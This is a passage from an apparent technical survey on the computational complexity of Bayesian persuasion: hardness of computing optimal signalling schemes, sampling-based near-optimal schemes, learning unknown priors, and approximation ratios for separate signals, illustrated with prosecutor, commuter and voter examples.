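The theorem concerns the sender's exact optimal value. In the problems constructed in the proof, the sender can get −1/2 by revealing nothing and can never get more than −1/2 + ε, so the optimal value is already known to within ε. The hard part is computing it more precisely than that. The proof's ε has on the order of n^10 binary digits, which is more than ten trillion for n = 20 actions. The theorem does not rule out finding a nearly optimal scheme, and sampling can find one.

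It also leaves open whether the sender can run the best scheme without computing its value, as the clerk does for the bridge. By linear programming duality, each regular action in the constructed problem has a weight, and the sender should send the special message whenever the weighted sum of the regular payoffs is below 1. With two coins both weights are 1, so the sender sends it when both coins land heads and withholds it when both land tails. With exactly one head the sum is exactly 1, and the weights do not determine the right frequency, which is three quarters in one case and a third in the other. A fast procedure would have to find the weights and also resolve such ties.

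The theorem has a single receiver, but a direct calculation shows that the exact value can also be #P-hard to compute for n receivers who each have their own part of the state. Each part is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the others. Receiver i gains nothing from adopting when the part is good and loses 1 when it is bad, so the receiver adopts only when certain that it is good (taking ties in the sender's favour). Receiver i has weight a_i, and the sender earns the amount by which the adopters' total weight exceeds half the weight of all receivers, or 0 if it does not. The best scheme tells each receiver the truth about their own part. Its expected payoff is K(a)/4, or 0.75 for weights 1, 2 and 3, so the scheme is trivial but its value is #P-hard to compute. If the receivers instead shared a state drawn from a short list, the sender could compute both the scheme and its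 value, because the objective is supermodular.

Whether it is hard to find a good scheme for such receivers depends partly on the prior. A correlated prior can make all n parts copies of one another. The joint outcome is then a shared state, and every hardness result for shared states applies, including the 63 per cent limit for submodular objectives. These results do not carry over to independent parts.

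Dughmi and Xu's paper on many receivers also shows that, for a listed shared state, the problem stays hard when the sender must draw each receiver's signal independently in each state. Their reduction starts from the problem of dividing items among bidders with submodular values. Each item becomes a receiver, and each bidder becomes a state in which every receiver loses 1 by adopting. In one further state, as likely as each of the others, every receiver gains 1 by adopting. Obedience then requires each receiver's probabilities of adopting in the bidder states to add up to at most 1, just as an auctioneer can hand out each item only once. The best scheme of this kind therefore corresponds to the best division of the items, which is NP-hard to approximate beyond about 63 per cent of the optimum.

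The same paper shows that the sender cannot ignore the objective either, although it could with two states. Suppose there are three receivers and ten equally likely states, one good and nine bad, and the sender profits from an adopter in only three of the bad states. A sender who takes this into account assigns one receiver to each of the three and earns 3/10. A scheme chosen without regard to which three states matter earns 1/10 on average over the possible choices of the three, so for some choice it earns at most a third of the best value.

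### One public message

When the sender must send every receiver the same signal, the problem is hard even if the state comes from a short list and the sender only wants to maximize the number of receivers who adopt. In a small example, five receivers are arranged in a ring, and there are five equally likely states, one belonging to each receiver. A receiver who adopts gains 1/2 if the state is their own, loses 1 if it belongs to a neighbour, and loses 1/20 otherwise.

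Two neighbours cannot both adopt after the same message. A receiver gains half as much from adopting in their own state as they lose in a neighbour's, so each would have to consider their own state at least twice as likely as the other's. That is possible only if both give the two states probability 0, in which case adopting can only bring a loss. At most two receivers in the ring can therefore adopt at once. The sender can achieve this by announcing two receivers who are not neighbours, one of whom owns the true state. Each of them then expects to gain 0.225 by adopting. On average 40 per cent of the receivers adopt, compared with 20 per cent if the sender reveals the state and none if it reveals nothing. Private messages would raise the figure to 68 per cent, because each receiver's gain in their own state can offset the losses from adopting in both non-neighbours' states and, 40 per cent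 of the time, in one neighbour's state.

For their general proof, Dughmi and Xu replace the ring with an arbitrary network of n points, which represent both the receivers and the states. The adopters after any message form an independent set, meaning that no two of them are neighbours. The proof uses a theorem of Khot and Saket about two kinds of network. In the first kind, almost all the points can be coloured with q colours, each used equally often, so that no neighbours share a colour. In the second, every independent set contains less than a fraction 1/q^(k+1) of the points. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, however large k is. In the first kind, the sender can announce the colour of the true state and persuade about a fraction 1/q of the receivers. In the second, no message persuades more than a fraction 1/q^(k+1). An algorithm that guaranteed any constant fraction of the best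 value would therefore tell the two kinds apart. Taking q = 3 and k = 1 gives values of about 1/3 and at most 1/9, so even approximating the best value to within 0.1 is NP-hard in general.

The hardness proof uses only as many states as receivers. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, the receiver guesses n independent bits after one public message, so there are 2^n states, yet computing the best scheme takes n divisions. The number of states alone therefore does not determine how hard the problem is. In their model each decision depends on one independent part of the state, whereas in the network every state affects every receiver.

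### Tolerating small mistakes

*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) determines how much easier the problem becomes if receivers accept small losses from following the sender. In one of its examples, three voters choose between two candidates by majority, and there are three equally likely states. The sender's candidate is worth 1 to each voter in one state, a different state for each voter, and −1 in the other two. The rival is worth −1/4 to every voter in every state. If the sender reveals the state, its candidate gets one vote. If the sender reveals nothing, each voter expects −1/3 from the sender's candidate and votes for the rival. The best scheme publicly rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. Two voters then expect 0 from the sender's candidate, which beats −1/4, so that candidate always wins.

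In larger elections, each public message produces one belief, and each voter's choice depends on whether that belief satisfies a linear inequality. The sender looks for beliefs that satisfy enough inequalities at once. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Castiglioni and colleagues prove that finding such beliefs takes more than polynomial time, even if each inequality may be violated by a small constant ε. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3SAT needs time exponential in n, where 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-variable clauses.

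The reduction divides the clauses into roughly √n groups and creates a state for each assignment to the variables in a group, so the number of states N is about 2^√n, ignoring smaller factors. Some voters support the candidate only if the belief is spread evenly over the groups, and others only if the assignments agree with each other. An algorithm that runs in time N^c for a constant c would solve 3SAT in time 2^(c√n), which contradicts the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis does not rule out an algorithm that runs in time N^(log N), because that is about 2^n.

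Even if some belief wins the election, the sender may be able to produce it only rarely. Castiglioni and colleagues deal with this by giving the sender many scrambled copies of the same problem instance, one for each message. Every message wins if the formula has a satisfying assignment, and no message wins if it has none, even when voters tolerate a loss of ε. The sender's chance of success is therefore either 1 or 0, so aiming for only a fraction of the best value does not make the problem easier.

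The lower bound matches an algorithm in the same paper. If k states are drawn at random from any belief, with k a suitable multiple of log n/ε², replacing the belief with the average of the draws changes all n receivers' comparisons by at most ε. The sender can therefore restrict attention to beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, list them all and solve a linear program. The running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000 that is about 10^30, compared with 10^9 for n³ and 10^301 for 2^n. The algorithm assumes that when a receiver finds several actions nearly equal, the sender can efficiently choose the ones the sender prefers.

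For 20 receivers with two actions each, and a loss of a tenth allowed in both obedience and payoff, the proof's formula gives k of about 23,600. There are then about 280 million beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/k when there are three states, and about 10^66 when there are 20.

Persuading voters is much easier if the sender may fall short of the required number of votes by a small fraction of the electorate. Castiglioni and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Cheng and others gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this version. In the hard elections, almost all the voters belong to large blocks that the sender must win, and a tiny group decides the result. An algorithm that can miss a small fraction of votes can ignore that group. Castiglioni and colleagues also report a polynomial-time method by Haifeng Xu for two-action receivers and submodular objectives, again allowing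 small losses.

### A few states, and one receiver with many choices

Xu also showed that the exact problem is tractable when the number of states is fixed, under a condition that excludes degenerate payoffs. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle. A receiver with two actions divides the triangle by a straight line, adopting on one side and not on the other. Twenty lines cut a triangle into at most 211 regions. Including the segments and crossing points where some receivers are indifferent, there are at most 801 pieces, and the set of willing adopters is constant on each. A linear program with one message per piece has 2,403 variables, instead of the three million needed to consider every set of adopters. This saving disappears as the number of states grows. With 20 states and 20 receivers, the number of regions can reach 1,048,575, one less than the number of sets of adopters.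 A joint outcome has m^n states, which grows with n, so a method that needs a fixed number of states does not apply.

The same difficulty appears with a single receiver whose action is a combination of choices. Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, consider a receiver who picks at most one item from each of several pairs. One person making n separate two-way choices behaves like n people who share a belief and make one choice each, so this problem is as hard to approximate as public persuasion. They also prove that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best value is NP-hard when the receiver buys a limited number of stocks, builds a network without loops (such as an electrical grid), or chooses a route through a road network. In all these cases, the receiver's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the chosen items.

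A fixed number of states again makes the problem tractable for a broad class of such constraints, including the stocks and the grid. Fujii and Sakaue also study a weaker kind of obedience, in which the receiver decides before hearing the recommendation whether to follow the scheme or take some fixed action, and cannot reconsider afterwards. One can then efficiently compute approximately optimal schemes for some important objectives, including submodular ones. This condition suits a receiver who subscribes to an adviser's service in advance, but one who can reconsider each recommendation may refuse some.

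### Channels that some receivers share

Many senders can address some receivers without the others, but cannot address each receiver alone. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models this with a set of channels, each of which reaches some of the receivers. One receiver dominates another if they see every channel that the other sees. The paper proves that one arrangement of channels is at least as good for the sender as another, for every prior and every set of payoffs, exactly when all the dominance relations in the first also hold in the second.

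An arrangement without dominating pairs is therefore as good as private messages, even if every receiver sees some of the others' channels. The proof uses a trick from cryptography. Suppose there are three channels, and each of three receivers sees a different two. To send a private yes or no to the receiver who sees channels A and B, the sender puts a random bit on A and either the same bit (yes) or the opposite one (no) on B. The other receivers each see only one of these bits and learn nothing. With six channels, 20 receivers can each see a different set of three, and no set contains another, so six channels can replace 20 private ones.

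A leak in one direction creates a dominating pair, and it can lower the sender's success rate. In the fellowship example, private letters guarantee every student at least one award. If the first programme can also read the letter to the second, it turns down a weak student whose only favourable letter is its own, because it sees that the other letter is unfavourable. The success rate falls to 2/3, the same as with one public letter.

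No other scheme does better. Let b be the second programme's belief that a student is excellent. If b is at least 1/2, that programme makes an award, and 2b is at least 1. If b is below 1/2, an award depends on the first programme, which knows everything the second knows, so its belief is 1/2 or more with probability at most 2b. The chance of an award is therefore at most 2b in both cases. Since b averages 1/3, the overall chance is at most 2/3.

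*Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies whole hierarchies, such as a company where supervisors see whatever their subordinates see. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a supplier needs two of three managers to buy it. The first manager buys if the product is at least as likely to be good as bad, and the other two buy if the probability that it is good is at least 2/3. With private messages, the supplier always succeeds. If the first manager sees the messages to the other two, who cannot see each other's, the best success rate is 5/6. If the second manager also sees the third's messages, the best rate falls to 3/4. A supplier who used the private scheme, unaware that the first manager sees everything, would succeed only half the time.

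Zabarnyi studies which objectives remain tractable with two states and two actions. If the supplier cares only about the number of buyers, or adds up a fixed value for each, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best scheme for any forest, a hierarchy in which each receiver has at most one direct superior. Supermodular objectives are among the easiest with private messages, but Zabarnyi proves that in a hierarchy they have no fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP, even if every branch is a chain of just three receivers. Such an approximation scheme would come within any chosen fraction δ of the best value in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/δ. Coarser guarantees are still possible, and Zabarnyi gives a simple algorithm that achieves a constant fraction of the best value when the hierarchy has limited depth, as most organisations do.

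Outside forests, a receiver may have two superiors who do not see each other's information. For such hierarchies, Zabarnyi rules out a fully polynomial approximation scheme, even with a single layer of supervision and an objective that depends only on the number of adopters and takes just three values. Babichenko and colleagues had earlier found a family of supermajority objectives that are tractable with private and with public messages but NP-hard for general channels. Persuasion can thus be harder between the private and public extremes than at either one, because the sender has to keep track of which beliefs refine which others. Babichenko and colleagues also give a scheme with a small additive loss for forests with a fixed number of states and additive objectives.

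### Receivers who affect one another

Externalities make the public problem hard even with two receivers. Castiglioni and colleagues describe two results for receivers who play a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss. Aviad Rubinstein proved that computing a nearly optimal public scheme takes at least quasi-polynomial time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an algorithm of Cheng and others matches this bound. Bhaskar and others ruled out polynomial-time approximation with arbitrarily small additive error, assuming instead that no fast algorithm can find a planted clique, a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

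In Zhou and colleagues' congestion games, where the sender wants to minimise the drivers' total cost, crowding makes the problem hard. If no two drivers could use the same road, the sender would do best by telling everyone the truth, because each driver's best choice would also minimise the total. When drivers can share roads, the truth can send everyone to the same good road. Their algorithm for public messages considers 64 patterns of road comparisons with three roads and about 10^27 with ten. They prove that the problem is NP-hard when the number of roads can grow, so no method can avoid this growth entirely unless P = NP.

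### What the assumptions support

The reductions are proved without any conjecture, but concluding from them that no fast algorithm exists requires one. The results above rely on conjectures of different strength.

| Result | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| No polynomial algorithm for the exact value with differing independent actions | P ≠ NP is enough |
| No constant-factor guarantee with one public message | P ≠ NP |
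| No fully polynomial scheme for supermodular objectives in hierarchies | P ≠ NP |
| No list of inequalities like Border's for the bridge | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse |
| No polynomial algorithm for public messages with small losses in obedience | the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| No polynomial scheme with small additive error in zero-sum games | hardness of finding planted cliques |

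Zabarnyi's theorems of November 2026 still assume P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption and could be false even if P ≠ NP. For example, an algorithm that solved 3SAT in time 2^√n would refute it without making 3SAT solvable in polynomial time. The quasi-polynomial lower bound would then no longer follow, but the constant-factor result for exactly obedient receivers would be unaffected. The #P-hardness result might still imply intractability even if P = NP, since nobody has shown that counting would then become easy.

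### Hard cases and typical ones

A hardness proof shows that any fast algorithm must fail on some inputs, but not how often such inputs arise. Several of the constructions above look unlike ordinary problems. The Khintchine constant K, for example, is easy to compute when the numbers are small. For 100 whole numbers no larger than 1,000, every total lies between −100,000 and 100,000, so a table with 200,001 entries, updated once for each number, counts the sign patterns that give each total. The hard lists must contain numbers whose digit count grows with the length of the list. Even for those, averaging over 10,000 random sign patterns estimates K with a standard error of at most 1 per cent of K. This follows from a classical inequality, quoted by Gopalan and colleagues, that K is within a factor of √2 of the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers.

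The NP-hardness result concerns what happens as the problem grows. A public problem with 20 receivers, 20 states and two actions has about 21 million variables, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. With 60 receivers, the same program would have more than 10^19 variables.

The planted-clique assumption is the only one in the table about random inputs. Even there, the random input is a network from which the proof builds a game, and a game that arose in a market or an election would have a different structure. Typical instances could still be hard, even without a proof that they are. A sender with a particular family of problems has to look for a regularity that an algorithm could use, such as few states, separate decisions or a hierarchy without crossing lines, or test an algorithm on that family directly.

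## Sampling guarantees: near-optimal schemes without listing the states

Every obedience condition is an average over states, so a sender can estimate it from a random sample of them. This helps a sender with sampling access to the prior, who can draw states at random, for example from past records or a simulator, but has no list of their probabilities. The parts of the state may be correlated in any way. However, solving the problem for a sample gives recommendations only for the states in it, and with 3.5 billion possible states, the true state will almost never be among them. In their paper on one receiver, Dughmi and Xu avoid this problem by adding the true state to the sample.

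### Hiding the true state

The sender fixes a tolerance ε and a list length K in advance. When a state occurs, the sender takes four steps:

1. Draw K − 1 other states from the prior.
2. Put the true state among them at a random position.
3. Solve the usual linear program as if each of the K entries had probability 1/K, but allow a recommended action to be up to ε worse for the receiver than the best alternative.
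4. Send the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state.

The program has one variable for each pair of a list entry and an action, however many states the prior allows. The sender draws a new list for the next state.

Suppose the prosecutor draws five past defendants and adds the current one, and the list contains two guilty and four innocent people. With ε = 0, the program recommends convicting both guilty defendants and two of the innocent ones. All six entries came from the same prior, so the current defendant is equally likely to be any of them. When the judge hears "convict", the current defendant is equally likely to be any of four people, two of whom are guilty, so the judge is willing to convict.

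The random position matters because a solver may, for instance, always choose the innocent defendants nearest the top of the list for conviction. If the current defendant always came first, the prosecutor would recommend conviction in almost every case, and the judge would learn almost nothing from the recommendation.

The same reasoning works for any list and any number of actions. Given the list, the receiver loses at most ε by following the recommendation, so the average loss over all lists is also at most ε. This bound holds even if the receiver sees the list, as long as they can't tell which entry is real.

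Obedience does not depend on the list length K, so a short list can hurt only the sender. With ε = 0 and a list of one, the prosecutor just tells the truth and the conviction rate is 1/3. The rate rises to 0.647 with a list of 10 and 0.665 with a list of 30. A prosecutor who knows the prior gets 0.667.

### How long the list must be

Dughmi and Xu prove that the sender's payoff is within ε of the best exactly obedient scheme, for any prior and for payoffs between −1 and 1, if

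```
K = 256 n² log(4n/ε) / ε⁴
```

With 10 actions and ε = 0.1, K is about 1.5 billion, and the sender would have to solve a program with 15 billion variables for every signal. If each action has three possible values, there are only 59,049 states, so listing them all would take far less computation. With three values per action, the number of states first exceeds K at 21 actions. At 30 actions there are 206 trillion states, and K is 16 billion. If payoffs vary continuously, there is no finite list of states, but the formula for K still applies.

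K is so large mainly because of rare recommendations. The proof starts from the best scheme and replaces every recommendation with a probability below ε/4n, which is 0.0025 in the example, with honest advice. This lowers the sender's expected payoff by at most ε/2. A loss of ε on one of the remaining recommendations may come to only ε²/4n, or 0.00025, when averaged over all states, so the sample must be large enough to estimate averages that precisely. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√K, so K has to grow with 16n²/ε⁴. The other factors account for the range of the payoffs and the need to estimate n² + 1 averages at once.

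The formula gives a list length that suffices even for the worst prior. For the prosecutor at ε = 0.1, that length is 45 million, although a list of 10 already comes within 0.02 of the best value. Since obedience holds at any length, a sender can start with short lists and check whether longer ones do better.

### Losses that no sample size removes

The scheme gives the sender slightly less than the optimal payoff and is only approximately obedient. Dughmi and Xu show that both losses are necessary by constructing pairs of priors that cannot be told apart with a small sample.

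Their example for obedience is a town that wants its commuters to walk. A commuter's payoff from driving is 1 in the rain and 0 in the sun, and the payoff from walking is 0.999 in the rain and 1 in the sun. In one version of the town it always rains, so commuters always prefer to drive and an exactly obedient scheme can never recommend walking. In the other version it is sunny about one day in 500, which is enough for an exactly obedient scheme to recommend walking every day.

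Suppose an algorithm draws 100 states. In the town with some sun, all 100 are rainy about 82 per cent of the time, and the algorithm must then recommend driving, because it might be in the other town. Commuters therefore walk on at most about 18 per cent of days, when they could have walked on all of them. The same failure occurs for any fixed sample size if the sun is rare enough and the cost of walking in the rain is small enough. If commuters will accept a loss of 0.001, the algorithm can recommend walking every day under both priors.

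For the sender's payoff, they use an example with three states and three actions. The receiver earns 1 for matching the action to the state, and the sender earns 1 when the receiver takes action 3. State 1 has probability 0.998. Under one prior, state 2 has the remaining 0.002, and under the other, states 2 and 3 have 0.001 each. If state 3 can occur, the best exactly obedient scheme earns the sender 0.003, and a scheme that matches this must often recommend action 3 in state 2. If state 3 cannot occur, action 3 never matches the state, so the receiver would lose far more than a small tolerance by following that advice. A sender who observes state 2 must therefore determine which prior is true, which takes on the order of 1,000 draws. This number grows without limit as states 2 and 3 become rarer.

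A sender who accepts a payoff at most 0.003 lower can ignore action 3. The bound on the number of draws is for the worst state. Dughmi and Xu left open whether an optimal and nearly obedient scheme could need few draws on average.

### Many receivers: learning the prices

Dughmi and Xu note in their paper on many receivers that the same method works for private signals without externalities. The sender solves the private program on the list, relaxing each obedience condition by ε. The sender must still solve a new program for every state.

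The prices from the shared-state algorithm offer a way to do most of the work once. There are only n of them, and the bound B(α) that they minimise is an expectation over states θ drawn from the prior, which random draws can estimate:

```
minimise over α ≥ 0    E [ max over S of  fθ(S) + Σ(i in S) αi ui(θ) ]
```

Stochastic subgradient descent, a standard method for such problems, uses one draw at a time. It starts with every receiver's Lagrange multiplier at zero. For each draw, the sender finds the best set S at the current multipliers and subtracts η u_i(θ) from the multiplier of each receiver i in S, where η is a small step size. Any multiplier that would fall below zero is set to zero. A receiver's multiplier therefore rises after a recommendation that would hurt them and falls after one that would help.

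With η = 0.1 in the example of the prosecutor and the judge, recommending conviction for an innocent defendant is worth 1 − α to the prosecutor, who does it while the price α is below 1. Each such recommendation raises α by 0.1, and each guilty defendant lowers it by 0.1. Because two thirds of defendants are innocent, α climbs to 1 and then stays close to it. In the long run the rises and falls must balance, so the prosecutor recommends conviction for as many innocent defendants as guilty ones, which is half of the innocent, as in the best scheme.

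The final price alone would not give this result, because of the ties that made prices insufficient in the shared-state algorithm. A price of 0.9 means recommending conviction for everyone, and a price of 1 means recommending it for no innocent defendant. The sender can deal with these ties by recording all the prices visited. When a state occurs, it picks one set of prices from the record at random and recommends the best set of receivers at those prices.

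If f lies between 0 and 1 and each u_i between −1 and 1, the sender's expected loss after T draws is at most ηn/2. A receiver's price after T draws is at least η times the total net harm from the recommendations they received, so their average loss per state is at most that price divided by ηT.

The prices must also stay bounded. One more adopter adds at most 1 to the sender's payoff, so once the price passes 1/c, the sender stops recommending adoption in a state where the receiver loses c by adopting. If a harmful adoption always means a loss of at least 0.1, no price rises much above 10. For the commuters the loss is only 0.001, so the price can reach 1,000.

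With 20 receivers, prices up to 10, η = 0.01 and 100,000 draws, the sender loses at most 0.1, and each receiver loses at most about 0.01 per state on average. The loss per recommendation can be larger for a receiver who rarely hears "adopt". These bounds hold even if the state is a joint outcome with 3.5 billion values and a correlated prior.

Each draw requires maximising f_θ(S) plus the sum of the weights of the receivers in S, so the method is fast only for objectives for which this maximisation is fast, such as anonymous and supermodular ones. Externalities would not add many multipliers, since there would still be one for each way a receiver could disobey. But a receiver's weight would depend on who else adopts, so sorting receivers by weight, which handles anonymous objectives, would no longer work.

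### Why public messages don't benefit

With a public signal, obedience must hold separately for each message and each receiver advised to adopt under that message, so 20 receivers need about 10.5 million dual variables instead of 20.

Sampling can still replace a joint outcome with a list of K states, but public persuasion is NP-hard to approximate even when the prior is given as an explicit list of states.

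### When the sender must learn the prior

The methods so far assume that the sender can draw from the prior at will and that the receivers know it. Neither assumption holds for a platform that starts recommending a new channel's videos. In *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021), neither side knows the prior at the start. In each of T rounds, the sender sees a new state and recommends an action. The sender's regret is the total payoff it loses compared with a sender who knows the prior.

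The algorithm keeps a set of candidate priors around the frequencies observed so far and uses a scheme that is persuasive under every prior in the set. Suppose the prosecutor has narrowed the probability of guilt to between 0.30 and 0.37. The scheme must persuade a judge who thinks it is 0.30, so the prosecutor can recommend convicting only 3/7 of the innocent. If the true probability is 1/3, the conviction rate is 0.619, instead of the 0.667 possible if the prosecutor knew that probability.

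The loss from this caution in each round is at most proportional to the size of the candidate set, which shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, so total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Zu and colleagues also construct a problem in which no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than √T, even if its recommendations have to be persuasive much less often.

This guarantee is of little use for a joint outcome. The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states and with 1/p², where p is the lowest probability of any state. With 3.5 billion states, p is below one in 3 billion, and the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 10^47. For at least the first 870 million rounds, the candidate set contains every prior, so the sender can only tell the truth.

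If the receivers know the prior, the sender can learn it from their actions. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) does this with a binary search. Suppose the prosecutor reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction m of the innocent. The judge then convicts on a "guilty" report exactly when the prior odds of guilt are at least m. Each such report can halve the range of possible odds, so 20 of them can narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. Estimating the odds that precisely by counting guilty defendants would take around a trillion cases. Regret grows only like log T, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in general.

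With two actions, it grows even more slowly, like log log T. Setting m slightly too low loses very little, but setting it too high loses the conviction, so the prosecutor should raise m toward the limit in small steps. If the range has width w, steps of w² need at most 1/w attempts that each lose at most about w, plus one failure. The total loss in a stage is therefore bounded, and the width shrinks from w to w². Starting from 1/2, five stages bring the width below one in 4 billion.

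The two-action case is also the one that carries over to joint outcomes. A single receiver with two actions has a single shadow price. As that price falls, the best scheme adds states in an order that depends only on the payoffs. The prior determines only where to stop, so the sender can search for that one point, whether there are two states or 3.5 billion. With more actions, the general algorithm estimates the whole prior, which has a separate probability for every state.

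*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) finds a similar simplification when the receiver underreacts to evidence. If the judge's belief moves only 80 per cent of the way from the prior to the correct belief, the prosecutor can report "guilty" for only 11/26 of the innocent, and the conviction rate falls from 2/3 to 8/13. A prosecutor who knows neither the prior nor the bias still needs to find only one number, the largest m at which the judge convicts.

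### Receivers who mislead or have other sources

A judge who appears in every round may acquit now to get more informative reports later. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study such a receiver, whose prior may also be wrong, so the sender can't learn it by counting states. Their algorithm discourages deception by delaying the effect of the receiver's actions on the sender's schemes. Suppose the delay is 50 rounds, the payoff in each round is at most 1, and the receiver values each round at 90 per cent of the one before. All payoffs after the delay are then worth at most about 0.05 today, so the receiver will lie only when the choice between actions is already close, and the sender's estimate will be only slightly wrong. The sender's regret over T rounds grows like log² T. The method requires the receiver to be less patient than the sender.

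Even a very good estimate of the prior can produce a bad scheme, because the best scheme often leaves the receiver indifferent, and a small error can then change their choice. Both papers therefore modify the estimated scheme so that its recommendations remain persuasive under slightly different priors.

A sender who computes a signal for each state as it occurs has no table to publish, so the receiver may also have to infer the scheme from past signals. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that having to infer the scheme hurts the sender most when the receiver's beliefs lie close to the point where they would change their action, as the judge's do under the prosecutor's best scheme. The paper also gives a lower bound, which depends on the number of states, on the number of samples the receiver needs.

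*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers a sender who knows the prior but cannot see another source that the receiver consults. Suppose the judge gets a tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. If the prosecutor's report alone makes guilt at least 30 per cent likely, a tip of "guilty" is enough for a conviction. If the report makes guilt at least 70 per cent likely, the judge convicts regardless of the tip.

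A prosecutor who doesn't know about the tip can discover it by varying the strength of the reports and recording how often the judge convicts. Among guilty defendants, the conviction rate jumps from 0 to 0.7 when the reported probability of guilt reaches 30 per cent, and to 1 when it reaches 70 per cent. Among the innocent, the rate jumps to 0.3 and then to 1 at the same two points. The prosecutor can infer how accurate the tip is from the positions and heights of these jumps. The best scheme then makes guilt 70 per cent likely after a "guilty" report and wins a conviction in 10/21 of cases, or about 48 per cent. The original scheme, designed for a judge without a tip, would win only 1/3.

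Vurankaya and Topcu apply the same idea to many states by moving along a line through the possible beliefs, where each private signal causes at most one jump. The method works for receivers with two actions, and its regret grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Computing the final scheme takes exponential time. The regret bound also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of states. For the joint outcome, which has 3.5 billion states, that square is about 10^19.

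The sender may instead know the prior but not the receivers' payoffs. If an adversary chooses the receivers' types each round and the sender sees only their actions, Bernasconi and colleagues show that regret over T rounds need not grow faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, for one receiver, was T^(4/5). The new algorithm describes each scheme by its payoff against each possible combination of types, so its regret depends on the number of combinations instead of the number of schemes. However, each round may take exponential time if the receivers don't report their types.

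### Receivers who only approximately maximise

The sampling scheme relies on receivers following a recommendation that is almost the best for them. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, instead let the receiver take any action whose payoff is within δ of the best. The sender wants a guarantee that holds whichever of these actions the receiver takes.

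Suppose the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the tolerance is 0.1. If the judge convicts whenever the expected payoff from convicting is within 0.1 of the best available, a "guilty" report needs to make guilt only 45 per cent likely, and the prosecutor can win 74 per cent of cases. If the judge might acquit whenever the expected payoff from acquitting is within 0.1 of the best, the report must make guilt 55 per cent likely, and the prosecutor can guarantee only 61 per cent.

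Under the pessimistic assumption, recommending a single action can be far from optimal. In Yang and Zhang's example, the sender and receiver have the same payoffs. There are two actions, A and B, and three states. In each of the first two states, which are about equally likely, the matching action has a payoff of 1 and the other has a payoff of 0. In the third, which is very rare, both actions have a payoff of 0. The receiver may take any action whose payoff is less than 1 below the best.

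If the sender reveals the state, the receiver matches it, because the wrong action would be worse by 1. If the receiver has any doubt about the state, the best action has an average payoff below 1, and the wrong one becomes acceptable. With only two messages, "take A" and "take B", at least one must be used for two states and so leaves some doubt. The sender can then guarantee itself only about 1/2, compared with nearly 1 with three messages. The tolerance in this example is as wide as the range of payoffs, so the loss of one half is an extreme case.

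In the standard model, the sender can merge two messages that lead to the same action. Here, merging is safe only if the two messages have the same best action and the same set of acceptable actions. With n actions, there can be n·2^(n−1) combinations of a best action and an acceptable set, or 5,120 for 10 actions. Yang and Zhang give exact polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed number of actions or a fixed number of states. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard and give a quasi-polynomial algorithm that comes within any fixed error of the best guarantee.

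With two actions, their program has only four messages, but it lists every state, so a joint outcome with 3.5 billion states would need about 14 billion variables. Sampling could shorten the list, because the conditions on each message are linear and would carry over from the sampled states to the true state. However, relaxing those conditions by ε would remove the protection they provide. If the sender keeps them exact, any fixed sample size again fails in the commuter example with payoffs shifted by δ.

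## Approximation ratios when each part is signalled separately

Most of the schemes so far rely on a sender who sees the whole state and coordinates all the messages. Often nobody can do that, because separate laboratories, branches or sellers each report on what they know. An approximation ratio usually measures the loss from separating the signals, as the share of the best coordinated payoff that the sender is guaranteed. The ratio depends mainly on how the separate messages combine to produce the outcome the sender wants.

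### Separate coin tosses for a shared state

Suppose first that the receivers share a state, that the sender sees it, and that the only restriction is a separate coin toss for each receiver. Without externalities, the sender can take the best coordinated scheme, keep each receiver's probabilities of hearing "adopt" and drop the correlation, and every receiver will still obey. Only the sender's payoff changes. The correlation gap of an objective f measures the largest possible change:

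```
gap(f) = max over x of   best average of f(S) when each i is in S with probability xi
                         ------------------------------------------------------------
                         average of f(S) when each i joins S independently
                         with probability xi
```

Suppose the sender needs one adopter among n receivers, each of whom can be told "adopt" in at most 1/n of the bad cases. If the sender coordinates the signals, exactly one receiver adopts in every bad case. If it randomizes independently for each receiver, at least one adopts with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 3/4 for two receivers, 0.651 for ten, and approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as n grows.

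For submodular objectives that never fall when more receivers adopt, independent tosses lose at most 1/e of the best coordinated average. The argument behind the continuous greedy algorithm's ratio proves this, because it also applies when all the inclusion probabilities rise to their final values x at a constant rate. The gap is therefore at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, and this bound is tight. Applying it in each state, Dughmi and Xu conclude in their paper on many receivers that some scheme with independent tosses always earns at least 1 − 1/e of the best private value, however many states there are. No constant bound holds for supermodular objectives. If the sender needs all n receivers and each can be persuaded half the time, coordination succeeds half the time and independent tosses succeed with probability (1/2)^n.

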